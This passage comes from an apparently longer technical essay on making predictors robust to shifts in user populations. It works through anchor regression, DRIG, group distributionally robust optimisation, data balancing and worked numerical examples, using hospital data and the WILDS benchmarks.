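Ordinary regression software can minimise this loss. The developer multiplies each hospital's average of every variable by √γ, leaves the differences between patients within a hospital unchanged, and runs least squares on the altered data. With γ = 4, if a hospital's patients are five years older than average, the regression treats them as ten years older. It therefore has to fit hospitals that differ more than the real ones did. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the altered data as artificially perturbed.

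The second term averages over patients, so a small hospital has little influence on it. When groups differ greatly in size, Rothenhäusler and colleagues usually recommend giving each one equal weight. Their bound on the resulting estimation error depends on the number of cases in the smallest group, so this weighting can't make up for a group with hardly any data.

### The shifts it protects against

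The anchor loss equals a worst-case risk under a linear structural causal model. In this model, the features X, the target Y and any hidden variables H depend linearly on one another, on independent noise ε and on the anchor A. The anchor contributes the term MA, where the matrix M determines how strongly A shifts each variable. In a new population, some other shift v replaces MA, and the rest of the model stays the same.

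Everything is linear, so for a given b there is a vector w such that

residual = w·ε + w·v

In the training data, v is MA. The hospital average of the residual is therefore w·MA and the remainder is w·ε. In the new population, the mean squared error is

E[(w·ε)²] + (w·v)²

The first term is the same as in the anchor loss. The second is at most γ times the training average of (w·MA)² if v belongs to the set

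C_γ = {v : vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ}

and some v in the set reaches that limit. The largest risk over C_γ is therefore exactly the anchor loss.

The symbol ⪯ means that the inequality holds in every direction, that is, for every weighted combination of the variables, such as age plus twice the blood pressure. In a permitted population, each combination shifts by at most √γ times its typical (root mean square) shift among the training hospitals. The guarantee doesn't cover shifts in directions in which those hospitals didn't differ.

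Ordinary regression, where γ is 1, therefore already protects against shifts as large as those in its training data. The guarantee also covers shifts that act directly on Y or on hidden variables, provided that the anchor acted on them in training. The causal guarantee that Bühlmann describes requires that shifts do not change the equation for Y. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues where the shift acts on a hidden variable, a predictor with the true causal coefficient has a larger error than both ordinary regression and anchor regression with γ = 5 at every size of shift they plot.

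### A linear model solved in full

A simple model gives the robust coefficient in closed form:

X = A + η
Y = β*X + ξ

Here β* is the causal coefficient. The anchor A has mean zero and is independent of both noise terms, but η and ξ may be correlated because a hidden variable affects both. Suppose a new population replaces A with a shift v whose second moments E[vvᵀ] are at most S. For anchor regression, S is γ E[AAᵀ]. The residual of a predictor b is

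Y − bX = ξ − (b − β*)·(η + v)

and its worst-case mean square is

E[ξ²] − 2(b − β*)·E[ηξ] + (b − β*)ᵀ(E[ηηᵀ] + S)(b − β*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = β* + (E[ηηᵀ] + S)⁻¹ E[ηξ]

The second term is the extra weight that the predictor puts on X because of the hidden link. As S grows in all directions, the inverse shrinks to zero and b tends to β*. If S grows in only some directions, part of the second term can remain. For example, if two features have uncorrelated noise terms, unlimited shifts in the first feature remove its extra weight but don't change the extra weight on the second.

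Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the method with a case of this model. The anchor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a hidden variable H has variance 1, and

X = A + H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise

where the noise terms also have variance 1. Then β* is 1, while E[η²] and E[ηξ] are both 2, so the formula becomes

b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ)

The next table gives the mean squared error for four values of γ when a new population shifts X by a fixed amount. A shift of 1 is the same size as the shifts in the training data.

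| γ | b | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Setting γ to 0 removes the differences between hospitals from the data, a common way of adjusting for them, and gives the predictor that performs worst under a large shift. Letting γ grow without limit gives the causal coefficient, whose error is the same for shifts of any size but is more than a third higher than ordinary regression's on the training data. With γ = 5, the error is lower than ordinary regression's for shifts above about 1.5 and lower than the causal coefficient's for shifts below about 3.5.

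As the allowed shifts grow without limit, the robust predictor's coefficient can differ from the causal one. In the main example of *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021), the anchor A is a socioeconomic variable that affects both a patient's current health X and her later health Y. If X = β_X A + noise and Y = αX + β_Y A + noise, the causal effect of X is α, but the predictor that withstands unlimited shifts in A has the coefficient α + β_Y/β_X. The extra term cancels A's direct effect on Y from the residual. Bühlmann uses the phrase "diluted form of causality" for solutions that are stable in this way without identifying causes.

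### Populations that differ in spread

Populations can differ in how much a feature varies even when its average is the same. One clinic might see patients with similar blood pressure while another sees both very high and very low readings. If the averages are equal, every linear predictor has the same average residual in both clinics. The anchor penalty is then zero for any coefficients, so anchor regression gives the ordinary least-squares solution for every positive γ.

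Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, therefore compare the whole risk in each environment. Their method, DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), minimises

lowest risk + γ × weighted average of (risk in each environment − lowest risk)

With γ = 0 this is ordinary regression on the environment with the lowest risk, and with γ = 1 it is ordinary regression on the pooled data. Larger values penalise a predictor whose risk rises when the environment becomes more variable.

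In the model from the last section, suppose one clinic has no shift, so that X = H + noise, while in a second clinic X also includes a random disturbance with mean zero and variance 2. If both clinics have equal weight, the second has an average excess risk of 2(b − 1)², and half of that enters the DRIG penalty. The solution is again b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ), which tends to the causal coefficient as γ grows. Anchor regression with the clinic as its anchor could not use this shift, because the disturbance has mean zero.

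Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG coincides with anchor regression if the environments differ only in their means. If the variances also differ, DRIG protects against shifts in strictly more directions than anchor regression does. Their basic result assumes a linear model in which one environment has smaller disturbances than all the others in every direction, a condition they relax later in the paper.

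*Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients* (Kennerberg and Wit, 2023) protects against a somewhat wider set of shifts and allows the model's coefficients to be random. The worst-case risk equals the risk in an undisturbed environment plus γ times the excess risk in the worst training environment. A developer who fears that new users will resemble the most difficult existing group has reason to minimize this risk rather than the average over all environments, which can be low even when the risk in one environment is high.

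### When the upstream variable is measured badly

A hospital may not record the upstream variable that drives the differences, such as income or smoking. Oberst and colleagues study the case where the developer has only a proxy for it, such as a patient's answer on a questionnaire. Let the true anchor A have variance 1 and the proxy be W = A + error. The reliability ρ is the share of W's variance that comes from A.

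Anchor regression with the true A protects against shifts whose mean square is at most γ. With W in its place, the limit is only

1 + (γ − 1) × ρ

If γ is 5 and half the variance of the proxy is error, the limit falls from 5 to 3. The developer could compensate with a larger γ if she knew the proxy's reliability, ρ, but in general ρ can't be identified from data on X, Y and W. With several upstream variables, even knowing the reliability may not be enough, because error can affect some directions more than others, and then no single γ restores the original set.

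A second proxy can solve the problem. Write R for the residual. The penalty with the true anchor is E[RA]²/E[A²]. If W replaces A, the numerator stays the same, because the error in W is unrelated to R, but the denominator rises to E[A²] plus the variance of the error. This is why the penalty becomes too small. Now let Z = A + a different error, and use

E[RW] × E[RZ] / E[WZ]

Both factors in the numerator equal E[RA]. The denominator is E[A²] because the two errors are independent and cancel on average, so the developer recovers the original penalty without observing A.

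The cancellation requires the two proxies' errors to be unrelated. Two questionnaires about smoking may not meet this condition if some patients are embarrassed and give the same false answer on both. Each proxy must also respond to every upstream variable of concern, so one proxy for income and another for smoking are not enough. Oberst and colleagues also derive a version for developers who know roughly how the population will shift, for example towards older patients. In this version, the set of permitted shifts need not be centred on the training average.

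### From regression to classification

For a label such as ill or not ill, the difference Y − bX is no longer a natural measure of error. In *Distributional Anchor Regression*, Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021) replace it with the score residual, which is the rate at which the log-likelihood of the observed label changes when a constant is added to the model's score for that case.

In logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability p, the score residual is simply Y − p. A patient with a forecast of 30% has a residual of 0.7 if she is ill and −0.3 if she isn't. The average residual in a hospital is then the share of patients who are ill minus the average forecast. The classification version of the anchor loss is

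average log loss + κ × average squared hospital mean of the score residual

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. It discourages classifiers that predict too much illness in one hospital and too little in another.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, use a probit link instead, which converts the score f into a probability with the cumulative normal distribution Φ. If φ is the normal density and the label y is +1 or −1, the residual is

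r = y × φ(f)/Φ(y × f)

A patient with a forecast of 30% then has a residual of 1.16 if she is ill and −0.50 if she isn't, which averages to zero if the forecast is right. According to Londschien and colleagues, the penalised loss is convex with the probit link but not with the logistic one. A convex loss has no false minima where fitting can get stuck. They needed this property for anchor boosting, which fits a long series of small decision trees to the anchor loss. They tested the method on data from intensive-care patients.

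The guarantees are weaker than those for linear regression. Kook and colleagues prove that if the score residuals are uncorrelated with the anchor, their mean stays the same under interventions on the anchor, provided the mean residual depends linearly on it. The proof doesn't cover the spread of the residuals or the worst-case loss. Londschien and colleagues say anchor boosting has no robustness guarantee like the one for the linear method, and rely on the intuition that making residuals similar across hospitals should help.

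The two-feature example shows how much the penalty can miss. Suppose the training data come from two populations, with q = 90% in one and 70% in the other. In each, half the labels are 1 and the ordinary classifier predicts 50% on average. The mean residual is zero in both, so the penalty is zero and the classifier stays the same however large κ is. The penalty responds to populations in which the classifier is wrong on average, and here its errors in opposite directions cancel.

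The difference in risk between the two populations would affect DRIG's penalty. But DRIG's guarantee wouldn't apply, because it assumes that the causal model's coefficients stay the same, and a change in q changes how strongly Y affects X2. For shifts like this, the developer has to set a limit on q directly.

### Stress-testing a classifier that already exists

Setting such a limit is also useful for someone who can't retrain the classifier, such as a hospital that has bought one. The hospital can specify which mechanism might change and by how much, then calculate the highest risk that could result.

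In the two-feature example, the mechanism is the one that generates X2 from Y. A classifier trained on the population with q = 90% has an average log loss of 0.10 when X2 agrees with the label and 1.67 when it doesn't. Anyone with labelled cases from the training population can estimate both numbers, because both kinds of case occur there. The loss in any other population is then about

1.67 − 1.57 × q

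If disagreements become at most three times as common, q is at least 70% and the worst loss is 0.57. By the same formula, this classifier does better than one using only X1 as long as q stays above 74%. For the classifier built for l = 0.7, the corresponding threshold is 60%. A hospital may find it easier to judge whether q could fall below 74% than to name the lowest value q could take.

Singh and colleagues study limits of this kind for named features. They use a causal graph to show which variables may change between environments, and a number to limit how much. One such limit restricts how many times more common any type of patient can become. If the limit is two, the worst-case loss is the average loss among the half of patients whose expected loss, given the named features, is highest. In the earlier example of predicting pneumonia from age, with 30% older patients, this half consists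 of all the older patients and some of the younger ones. Its average Brier score is 0.162, the same as at a hospital where 60% of patients are older.

They use the same calculation to evaluate a fixed treatment policy, such as a rule for prescribing drugs by age, before a hospital with a different mix of patients adopts it. The result is then the lowest average outcome the policy could have.

Such a set is smaller because it restricts both which mechanism can change and how much it can change. If a developer limits only the overall distance between the new distribution and the training distribution, the set includes many changes that no real hospital would produce. Shen and colleagues similarly object that a distance limit wide enough to include one distant population also includes everything else at that distance. If the developer names a mechanism but doesn't limit how much it can change,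 the set again allows the unlimited shifts of the previous view.

The method of Singh and colleagues requires that no hidden variable confound the observed ones, and it works only for variables that have no causes within the model, such as age. It does not cover the choice of X-ray machine, which depends on how ill the patient is, though Singh and colleagues point to work by Subbaswamy and colleagues that evaluates risk under bounded changes in such mechanisms. A stress test of one mechanism also gives no evidence about the others, so a hospital's classifier could pass a test for a change in age mix and still fail on images from a new type of scanner.

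### How large a shift to prepare for

All these methods require someone to choose a number, such as γ or l, before they can produce a predictor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing γ using only data from the training populations. The developer repeatedly leaves out some of the hospitals, fits the model to the rest for many values of γ, and records the error in each hospital left out, then picks the γ that minimises a high quantile of these errors, such as the 90th percentile.

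One test of this kind used 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, with the day as the anchor and the weather as the features. On the easiest days, at the 5th percentile, a γ of about 0.35 gave the lowest error. At the 90th percentile, the best γ was about 2 and reduced the error by 10% compared with ordinary regression. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the best γ was chosen on the same held-out days used to measure the improvement.

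Kook and colleagues predicted house prices in 506 districts of the Boston area, leaving out one town at a time when fitting the model. Beacon Hill, Back Bay and North End were consistently the hardest places to predict. A penalty improved predictions there, up to a certain strength, but made them worse in most other towns. Mild penalties, equivalent to a γ of 3 or 21 in their linear model, improved the worst cases noticeably and made predictions elsewhere only slightly worse.

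Both results fit the theory. They also show that a developer who uses held-out data to choose γ must still decide which measure of error to minimise, since minimising the average error leads to a smaller γ than minimising the 90th percentile. Under a normal distribution, a formula gives γ for each percentile (3.84 for the 95th), but Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against relying on it because real data aren't normal.

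The procedure's larger difficulty is its assumption that future populations will differ from the training data in much the way that the training populations differ from one another. Rothenhäusler and colleagues state this assumption openly. It is plausible for next month's bicycle rentals, but much less so for a system that moves to a new country. The assumption can't be tested on the training data, for the same reason that those data can't show that an invariant feature will remain invariant.

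The choice of γ sometimes makes no difference. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if the coefficients are the same for γ = 0 and for unlimited γ, they are the same for every value in between. A developer can check this before choosing γ. Under further conditions, the risk of such a predictor also stays constant however large the shift, as long as it follows directions in which the anchor moved the training data.

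When the choice does matter, a rough guess can still be better than either extreme. In the two-feature example, a developer who builds for l = 0.7 when q is really 90% has a loss of 0.34 instead of 0.25. One who builds for l = 0.9 when q is really 50% has a loss of 0.88 instead of 0.50. Overestimating the shift therefore adds less loss here than underestimating it, and at q = 50% the intermediate classifier (l = 0.7) has a loss only 0.06 higher than the invariant one. But if the relation reverses and q falls to 10%, the intermediate classifier's loss rises to 0.78, and only the invariant classifier is unaffected.

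Shen and colleagues offer a variant of DRIG that uses samples from the new population to choose its settings, but a developer doesn't have such samples before launch. Without them, the number of training populations limits what anyone can learn about the size of future shifts. The chest X-ray network tested by Zech and colleagues had two training hospitals, so its developers could observe only one difference between hospitals. No method of holding out data would have let them predict whether Indiana would differ by half as much or five times as much.

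## The view that it should protect the worst-served group of users

A developer with data from two hospitals can measure how well a classifier works for the patients of those two, but not how much a third will differ. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses such measurements. The developer divides the training data into groups of users and chooses the classifier with the smallest risk in its worst-served group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worked out how to do this with large neural networks.

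One reason to train a classifier to protect the worst-served group is fairness to small groups, whose results barely affect average performance. This training also protects against a change in who uses the system.

### Why the worst mix of users is a single group

Let R_g(f) be the risk of classifier f in group g, and let π_g be that group's share of the users. The risk in the whole population is then a weighted average:

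risk of f = sum over all groups of π_g × R_g(f)

The upstream variable is the group a user belongs to. An intervention on it changes the shares π_g, but the features and labels within each group keep the same distribution. A weighted average can't be larger than its largest term, and it equals that term if everybody belongs to the group with the highest risk. Therefore

largest risk of f over all mixes = largest R_g(f) over all groups

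Group DRO minimises the right-hand side, so it trains for the worst case over every possible intervention on group membership. The developer has to choose the groups, but not a number such as γ or l. The guarantee covers unseen mixes of these groups, but not a group missing from the training data or a change within a group.

### A small group with a weaker signal

Suppose 90% of users belong to group A, where X2 agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 10% belong to group B, where it agrees 60% of the time. X1 agrees with the label 80% of the time in both groups. In the pooled data, X2 agrees in 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87% of cases, more than X1's 80%, so ordinary training produces a classifier that follows X2.

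Any classifier that gives X2 a positive weight has a higher log loss in group B than in group A. Group DRO therefore produces the classifier that is best for group B, which has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 on X2. The weight on X1 is larger, at 1.39, so the classifier's predictions follow X1.

| | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on X2 | 1.90 | 0.41 |
| Error in group A | 10% | 20% |
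| Error in group B | 40% | 20% |
| Average error | 13% | 20% |
| Log loss in group A | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Log loss in group B | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Among 1,000 users, group DRO prevents 20 errors in group B and causes 90 more in group A. A developer who only counts errors and expects the mix of users to stay the same would therefore prefer ordinary training. Group DRO becomes the better choice if group B might grow to more than a third of users, because ordinary training then has an average error above 20%. A developer may also choose group DRO because errors do more harm in group B, or because badly served users may leave.

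The trade-off exists only because the classifier isn't given each user's group. If it were, it could use X2 for group A and X1 for group B, with error rates of 10% and 20%. Group DRO, as Sagawa and colleagues define it, uses group labels in training but not afterwards.

### When group DRO removes an unstable feature

The classifier in the example isn't an invariant predictor, because it still uses X2 and the best prediction from both features differs between groups A and B. A developer with the bounded view would build the same classifier for l = 0.6, except that here the limit comes from the data. In a population where X2 agreed with the label only 10% of the time, this classifier would have a log loss of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the classifier that ignores X2.

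Group DRO removes X2 if some mix of the groups makes it useless. For example, if X2 agreed with the label 40% of the time in group B, it would agree exactly half the time in a population with 20% of users from group A and 80% from group B. Ignoring X2 would then be the best protection against all mixes.

Developers can create such a mix by grouping examples by label and a suspect feature instead of by user, as Sagawa and colleagues do. In the two-feature example this gives four groups, one for each combination of Y and X2. When all four are equally common, the population has q = 50%, and no classifier beats the one that uses only X1. That invariant classifier also has the same loss in all four groups, so group DRO selects it, but the developer must already suspect X2 to define the groups this way.

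A low worst-group risk is not itself evidence of invariance, because a classifier could have a moderate loss in every group even though the relationship between features and label differs from group to group. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Distributional Stability among Sub-populations*, propose a separate measure, the largest difference between the distribution of Y given X in any sufficiently large subpopulation and the same distribution in the whole population. Their measure compares two distributions, while worst-case risk describes performance in only one.

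### How the training works

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to one. At each step it takes an example from some group and computes the loss. It multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights so they add up to one again. Then it adjusts the classifier, in proportion to the group's weight, to reduce the loss on this example.

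Groups with high losses thus gain influence gradually. Suppose groups A and B both start with a weight of 50%, and the algorithm processes one example from each, with losses of 0.26 and 0.65. If η is 0.1, the weights become 49% and 51%. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier method, which put all the weight on the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their own method takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

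For convex losses, the expected gap between the classifier's worst-group risk and the lowest possible one has a proven upper bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The bound also grows at least in proportion to the number of groups, so twice as many groups require about four times as many steps for the same guarantee. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks because their losses aren't convex.

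Neural networks create a more basic difficulty, because they can memorise their training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of 162,770 celebrity photos that includes only 1,387 blond men. With the usual settings, the network correctly classified almost all the training photos in each group. This left group DRO with almost no training loss to reduce, and its worst-group accuracy on new photos was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training.

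The solution was to use a much stronger penalty on large network weights, so that the network could no longer memorise every photo. Worst-group accuracy was then 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training, which fit the other photos at the expense of the rare group. Average accuracy was 93.5% with group DRO and 95.8% with ordinary training.

Small groups need extra attention even then, since a network fits their training examples more closely than new ones. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. With group DRO and the strong penalty, this group's accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they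 tune. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Protection without group labels

Many services don't record which group a user belongs to, sometimes for reasons of privacy. A developer can instead protect every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data, whoever is in it. If a subpopulation may contain any cases at all, the worst one consists of the cases with the highest losses. Its average loss is known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and it equals

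smallest value over η of: η + (1/α) × E[max(loss − η, 0)]

Here η is a loss threshold, and at its best value a share α of the cases have losses above it. Training optimizes the classifier and the threshold together.

Minimising CVaR protects against subpopulations that no real group resembles. When α is 10%, the size of group B, one can select a subpopulation from the cases where X1 and X2 disagree, containing up to 21% of all users, in which each label is equally common whatever the features. The features are useless there, so no classifier can beat a 50% forecast. The classifier that minimises CVaR therefore forecasts 50% for everybody, which helps neither group A nor group B.

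The problem with the set is that it includes subpopulations selected by their labels. In *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong allow only subpopulations selected by features, and assume that the relation between features and label stays the same. The worst-case formula is the same except that the expected loss given the features replaces the loss of each case, as in the stress test for a change in age mix. Random label errors then average out instead of receiving all the weight.

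A regression line that has to pass through the origin illustrates the difference between CVaR training and the feature-based method. In this example, 85% of the points are on the right, where they are noisy and rise with X. The other 15% are on the left, where they have no noise and fall with X. Ordinary training fits the right side and has large errors on the left. CVaR training concentrates on the noisiest points, most of which are on the right, so it doesn't help the left side much either. The feature-based method finds a nearly flat line with similar losses on both sides.

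The expected loss given the features is hard to estimate if each combination of features occurs only once, and easier if several annotators have labelled the same case. For data without such repeated labels, Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with the features. The more features there are, the more slowly their guarantee improves with extra data.

Feature-based protection also leaves group B's error at 40% in the two-feature example. The ordinary classifier already gives the best forecast for every combination of features in the pooled data, so it is optimal for every subpopulation selected by features. The assumption rules out differences in what X2 indicates about the label, but group B differs in exactly this way. Duchi and colleagues recognise that hidden causes can make the assumption false, and derive a looser bound on the worst-case loss that allows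 for them.

Another approach is to protect against all distributions within some statistical distance of the training data, a set known as a divergence ball. For one family of distances, the Rényi divergences, Duchi and colleagues show that the worst-case risk over feature distributions is

smallest value over η of: η + c × (E[max(expected loss − η, 0)^p])^(1/p)

where c grows with the permitted distance. With p = 1 this has the same form as CVaR, and a larger p gives more weight to extreme losses. A wide ball again includes implausible distributions, so Sagawa and colleagues prefer groups chosen with some knowledge of the problem.

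### Results on product reviews and online comments

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with real shifts, includes a direct test on new users. In its Amazon dataset, classifiers predict a product review's star rating, from one to five, based on its text. The training data contain 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test data contain reviews by 1,334 other people. The main score is the accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile, so accuracy is higher for about nine in ten users.

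DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, had an average accuracy of 71.9% with ordinary training, and its accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile was 53.8%. Group DRO, with each reviewer as a group, did slightly worse on both measures, at 70.0% and 53.3%. Accuracy for individual users ranged from 12% to 100%. Chance alone can't account for the low scores, because the 10th percentile would be about 65% if the model were equally accurate for everyone.

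The theory explains part of this failure, since a new reviewer isn't a mix of old ones. But group DRO also did worse on new reviews by people in the training data, with a 10th percentile of 55.8% against 57.3%. Some of these people contributed only 75 reviews to the training data, so a network could easily learn quirks of the worst-served reviewers that don't recur in their later reviews.

Later methods changed these numbers only a little. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), which adds artificial training examples, reports the best 10th percentile among the methods it compares, but a lower average than ordinary training. In *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023), the best of several weighting schemes scored 56.0% on validation data, while ordinary training and group DRO both scored 54.7%.

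A more recent approach gives the classifier information about the user. One reviewer in the Amazon data gave five stars to shoes whose colour "fades very quickly", while another reviewer with the same complaint might have given three. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) adds 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings, to the text the model receives. This gave higher average and 10th-percentile accuracy than ordinary training on single reviews. It is like giving the two-feature classifier each user's group, A or B. The method needs some other text from each new user, so it can't help with a person's first review.

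Group DRO did better on CivilComments, another WILDS dataset, where the task is recognising toxic comments on news articles. The comments are divided into 16 groups by whether they are toxic and which of eight identities they mention, such as female, Muslim or Black. These are groups of comments rather than users, because nobody recorded who wrote the comments. The same groups occur in training and testing, so this is the kind of shift group DRO assumes.

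With ordinary training, the classifier was 92.2% accurate on average but only 56.0% accurate on the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0% and lowered the average to 89.9%. But showing the model toxic and non-toxic comments equally often raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%, and the 0.8-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Neither method eliminated the gaps between groups. A version of group DRO that balanced only the two labels still wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless comments that mentioned Black people, compared with 7% of those that mentioned Christians. Researchers have also tried invariant training on toxicity classifiers.

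CivilComments was the only one of the ten datasets on which group DRO beat ordinary training. The other nine all test on hospitals, countries, users or other sources that are missing from the training data.

### Balancing the groups instead

When the groups are defined by both the label Y and the suspect feature X2, balancing them makes every combination of Y and X2 equally common. X2 then no longer predicts Y, so ordinary training on the balanced data does not reward the classifier for using it. A developer can balance the data by showing examples from the rare groups more often, or by discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest.

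Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared both options with group DRO, giving each method the same number of tuning attempts. The table shows accuracy in the worst group. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the suspect feature is the presence of words like "never".

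| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Rare groups shown more often | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Large groups cut down | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Group DRO and balancing did about equally well on three of the four datasets, and discarding data was about seven times faster than group DRO. Ordinary training did far better on CelebA than the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, partly because Idrissi and colleagues chose the version with the highest worst-group accuracy from many.

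MultiNLI is an exception. Its smallest group has 1,521 examples, so cutting all six groups to that size discards about 96% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is too much to discard, because negation words appear in only a small share of the sentences and the classifier has to learn other features anyway. Group DRO can reduce the classifier's reliance on these words without completely removing the correlation.

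Discarding data can help the worst-served group even when the discarded examples are good. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves this for a linear classifier whose boundary depends on the most extreme examples, when the features have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). A larger group will by chance contain more extreme examples, so it has more influence on the boundary.

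Balancing the user groups and using group DRO can give different classifiers. If groups A and B have equal weight in training, X2 agrees with the label 75% of the time, and its weight in the classifier is 1.10. The error is 20% in both groups, as with group DRO, but the log loss is 0.31 in A and 0.52 in B, compared with 0.41 and 0.49 under group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that with a convex loss, some set of group weights always reproduces the group DRO solution. In this example, all the weight goes to group B. They also show that such weights may not exist for the non-convex losses of neural networks.

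### Finding the groups automatically

Labelling a group for every training example is expensive, so several methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice trains one model briefly, then trains a second on data in which the first model's mistakes appear more often. The first model is expected to rely on the easiest features, so its mistakes should come from groups where those features are misleading. Idrissi and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary training, the method raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 67.8% but lowered it on CelebA to 75.6%.

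In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) infer the groups during training rather than from a separate first model. They compute an average internal representation for each class, then measure how much closer each example is to its own class's average than to the other's. Examples below the median on this measure form one environment and the rest form another, and a penalty discourages relations that differ between the two. Afterwards, they refit the last layer on data with balanced groups and choose the version that then does best in its worst group. They report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels.

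The size of the improvement is uncertain because the comparison uses published results from experiments with different set-ups. The median split puts half the data in each environment, while a rare group may contain only 1% of it. Wang and colleagues can therefore bound the risk in the real groups only if they also assume that each group resembles one of the inferred environments.

Their method still needs group labels for the validation data, the held-out examples used to compare versions of a classifier. Idrissi and colleagues found these labels more important than group labels for the training data. When they selected versions by average accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. A service that has never recorded its users' groups would therefore have to collect group labels for at least some users.

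### When the worst group is only noisy

A group can have the highest loss because its labels are unreliable, in which case no classifier can serve it well. Suppose one user in a hundred belongs to a group C whose labels are coin tosses. Every classifier has a log loss of at least 0.69 on this group, and only a constant forecast of 50% reaches that minimum. Group DRO would then forecast 50% for all users, making the classifier useless for groups A and B without helping group C.

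Real groups are rarely this bad, but the concern applies to both benchmarks. Annotators may disagree more about comments that mention certain identities, as *WILDS* acknowledges, and some reviewers may write reviews that reveal little about their ratings. In the 2023 comparison of weighting schemes, ordinary training produced a classifier that was right on only 4 of 75 reviews (5.3%) for the worst-served Amazon user. Random guessing would get about 15 right. Accuracy this far below chance suggests that the user applies the star scale in an unusual way rather than carelessly, but the worst-group loss by itself doesn't distinguish the two.

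One remedy is to use each group's excess loss, which is its loss minus the lowest loss any classifier could reach in that group. Group C would then no longer dominate, because its excess loss is zero under a 50% forecast and small under any cautious one. The correction also changes how the classifiers compare on groups A and B, where the lowest possible losses are 0.25 and 0.49. Group DRO leaves group A with an excess of 0.16, about the same as group B's excess under ordinary training. Weighting the two groups equally reduces the excess to about 0.05 in A and 0.04 in B.

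This correction requires knowing how well a classifier could do in each group, and small groups rarely provide enough data to estimate this. Comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the CivilComments training data, too few to train an accurate classifier on them alone. It is therefore unclear from the WILDS results how much of the gap between the average and the worst group a better classifier could close.

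## The view that ordinary training and more data are enough

Better data can improve a classifier, and so can a different training objective. Researchers who take this view would train in the ordinary way on the widest range of people they can find, and collect labels from a new population when one appears. They think robust methods give up too much accuracy to protect against shifts that may never happen. In the two-feature example, ignoring X2 protects against a fall in q but doubles the errors at q = 90%.

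Broad training data can make a robust or invariant objective unnecessary. Suppose half the training cases come from a population with q = 90% and half from one with q = 10%. X2 then agrees with the label in exactly half of the pooled cases, so ordinary training ignores it. If the features also reveal which population a case comes from, as chest X-rays reveal the hospital, ordinary training learns to follow X2 in the first population and predict the opposite in the second. Its error is then 10% in both, half that of the invariant classifier. But the extra data must be varied, because a million more cases from the population with q = 90% would only add evidence that X2 is the better predictor.

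Labels from the new population help even more directly. With a hundred labelled cases, the developer can estimate q to within about 10 percentage points and no longer has to guess whether X2 is still useful.

Developers can also start from a model pretrained on much wider data. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines models that learn by predicting one column of a table from a selection of the others. A table with ten columns provides about 5,000 such tasks, since any column can be the target and any subset of the rest can be the features. Training on more tasks from the same tables consistently improved predictions on new datasets. This is only indirect evidence about user populations, because a new dataset is different from an old task with new users.

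### Thirteen methods against ordinary training

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared ordinary training with 13 methods designed for new environments. They used seven image datasets, including photographs and drawings of the same objects, wildlife pictures, and handwritten digits that had been artificially coloured or rotated. In each experiment they hid one environment, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one.

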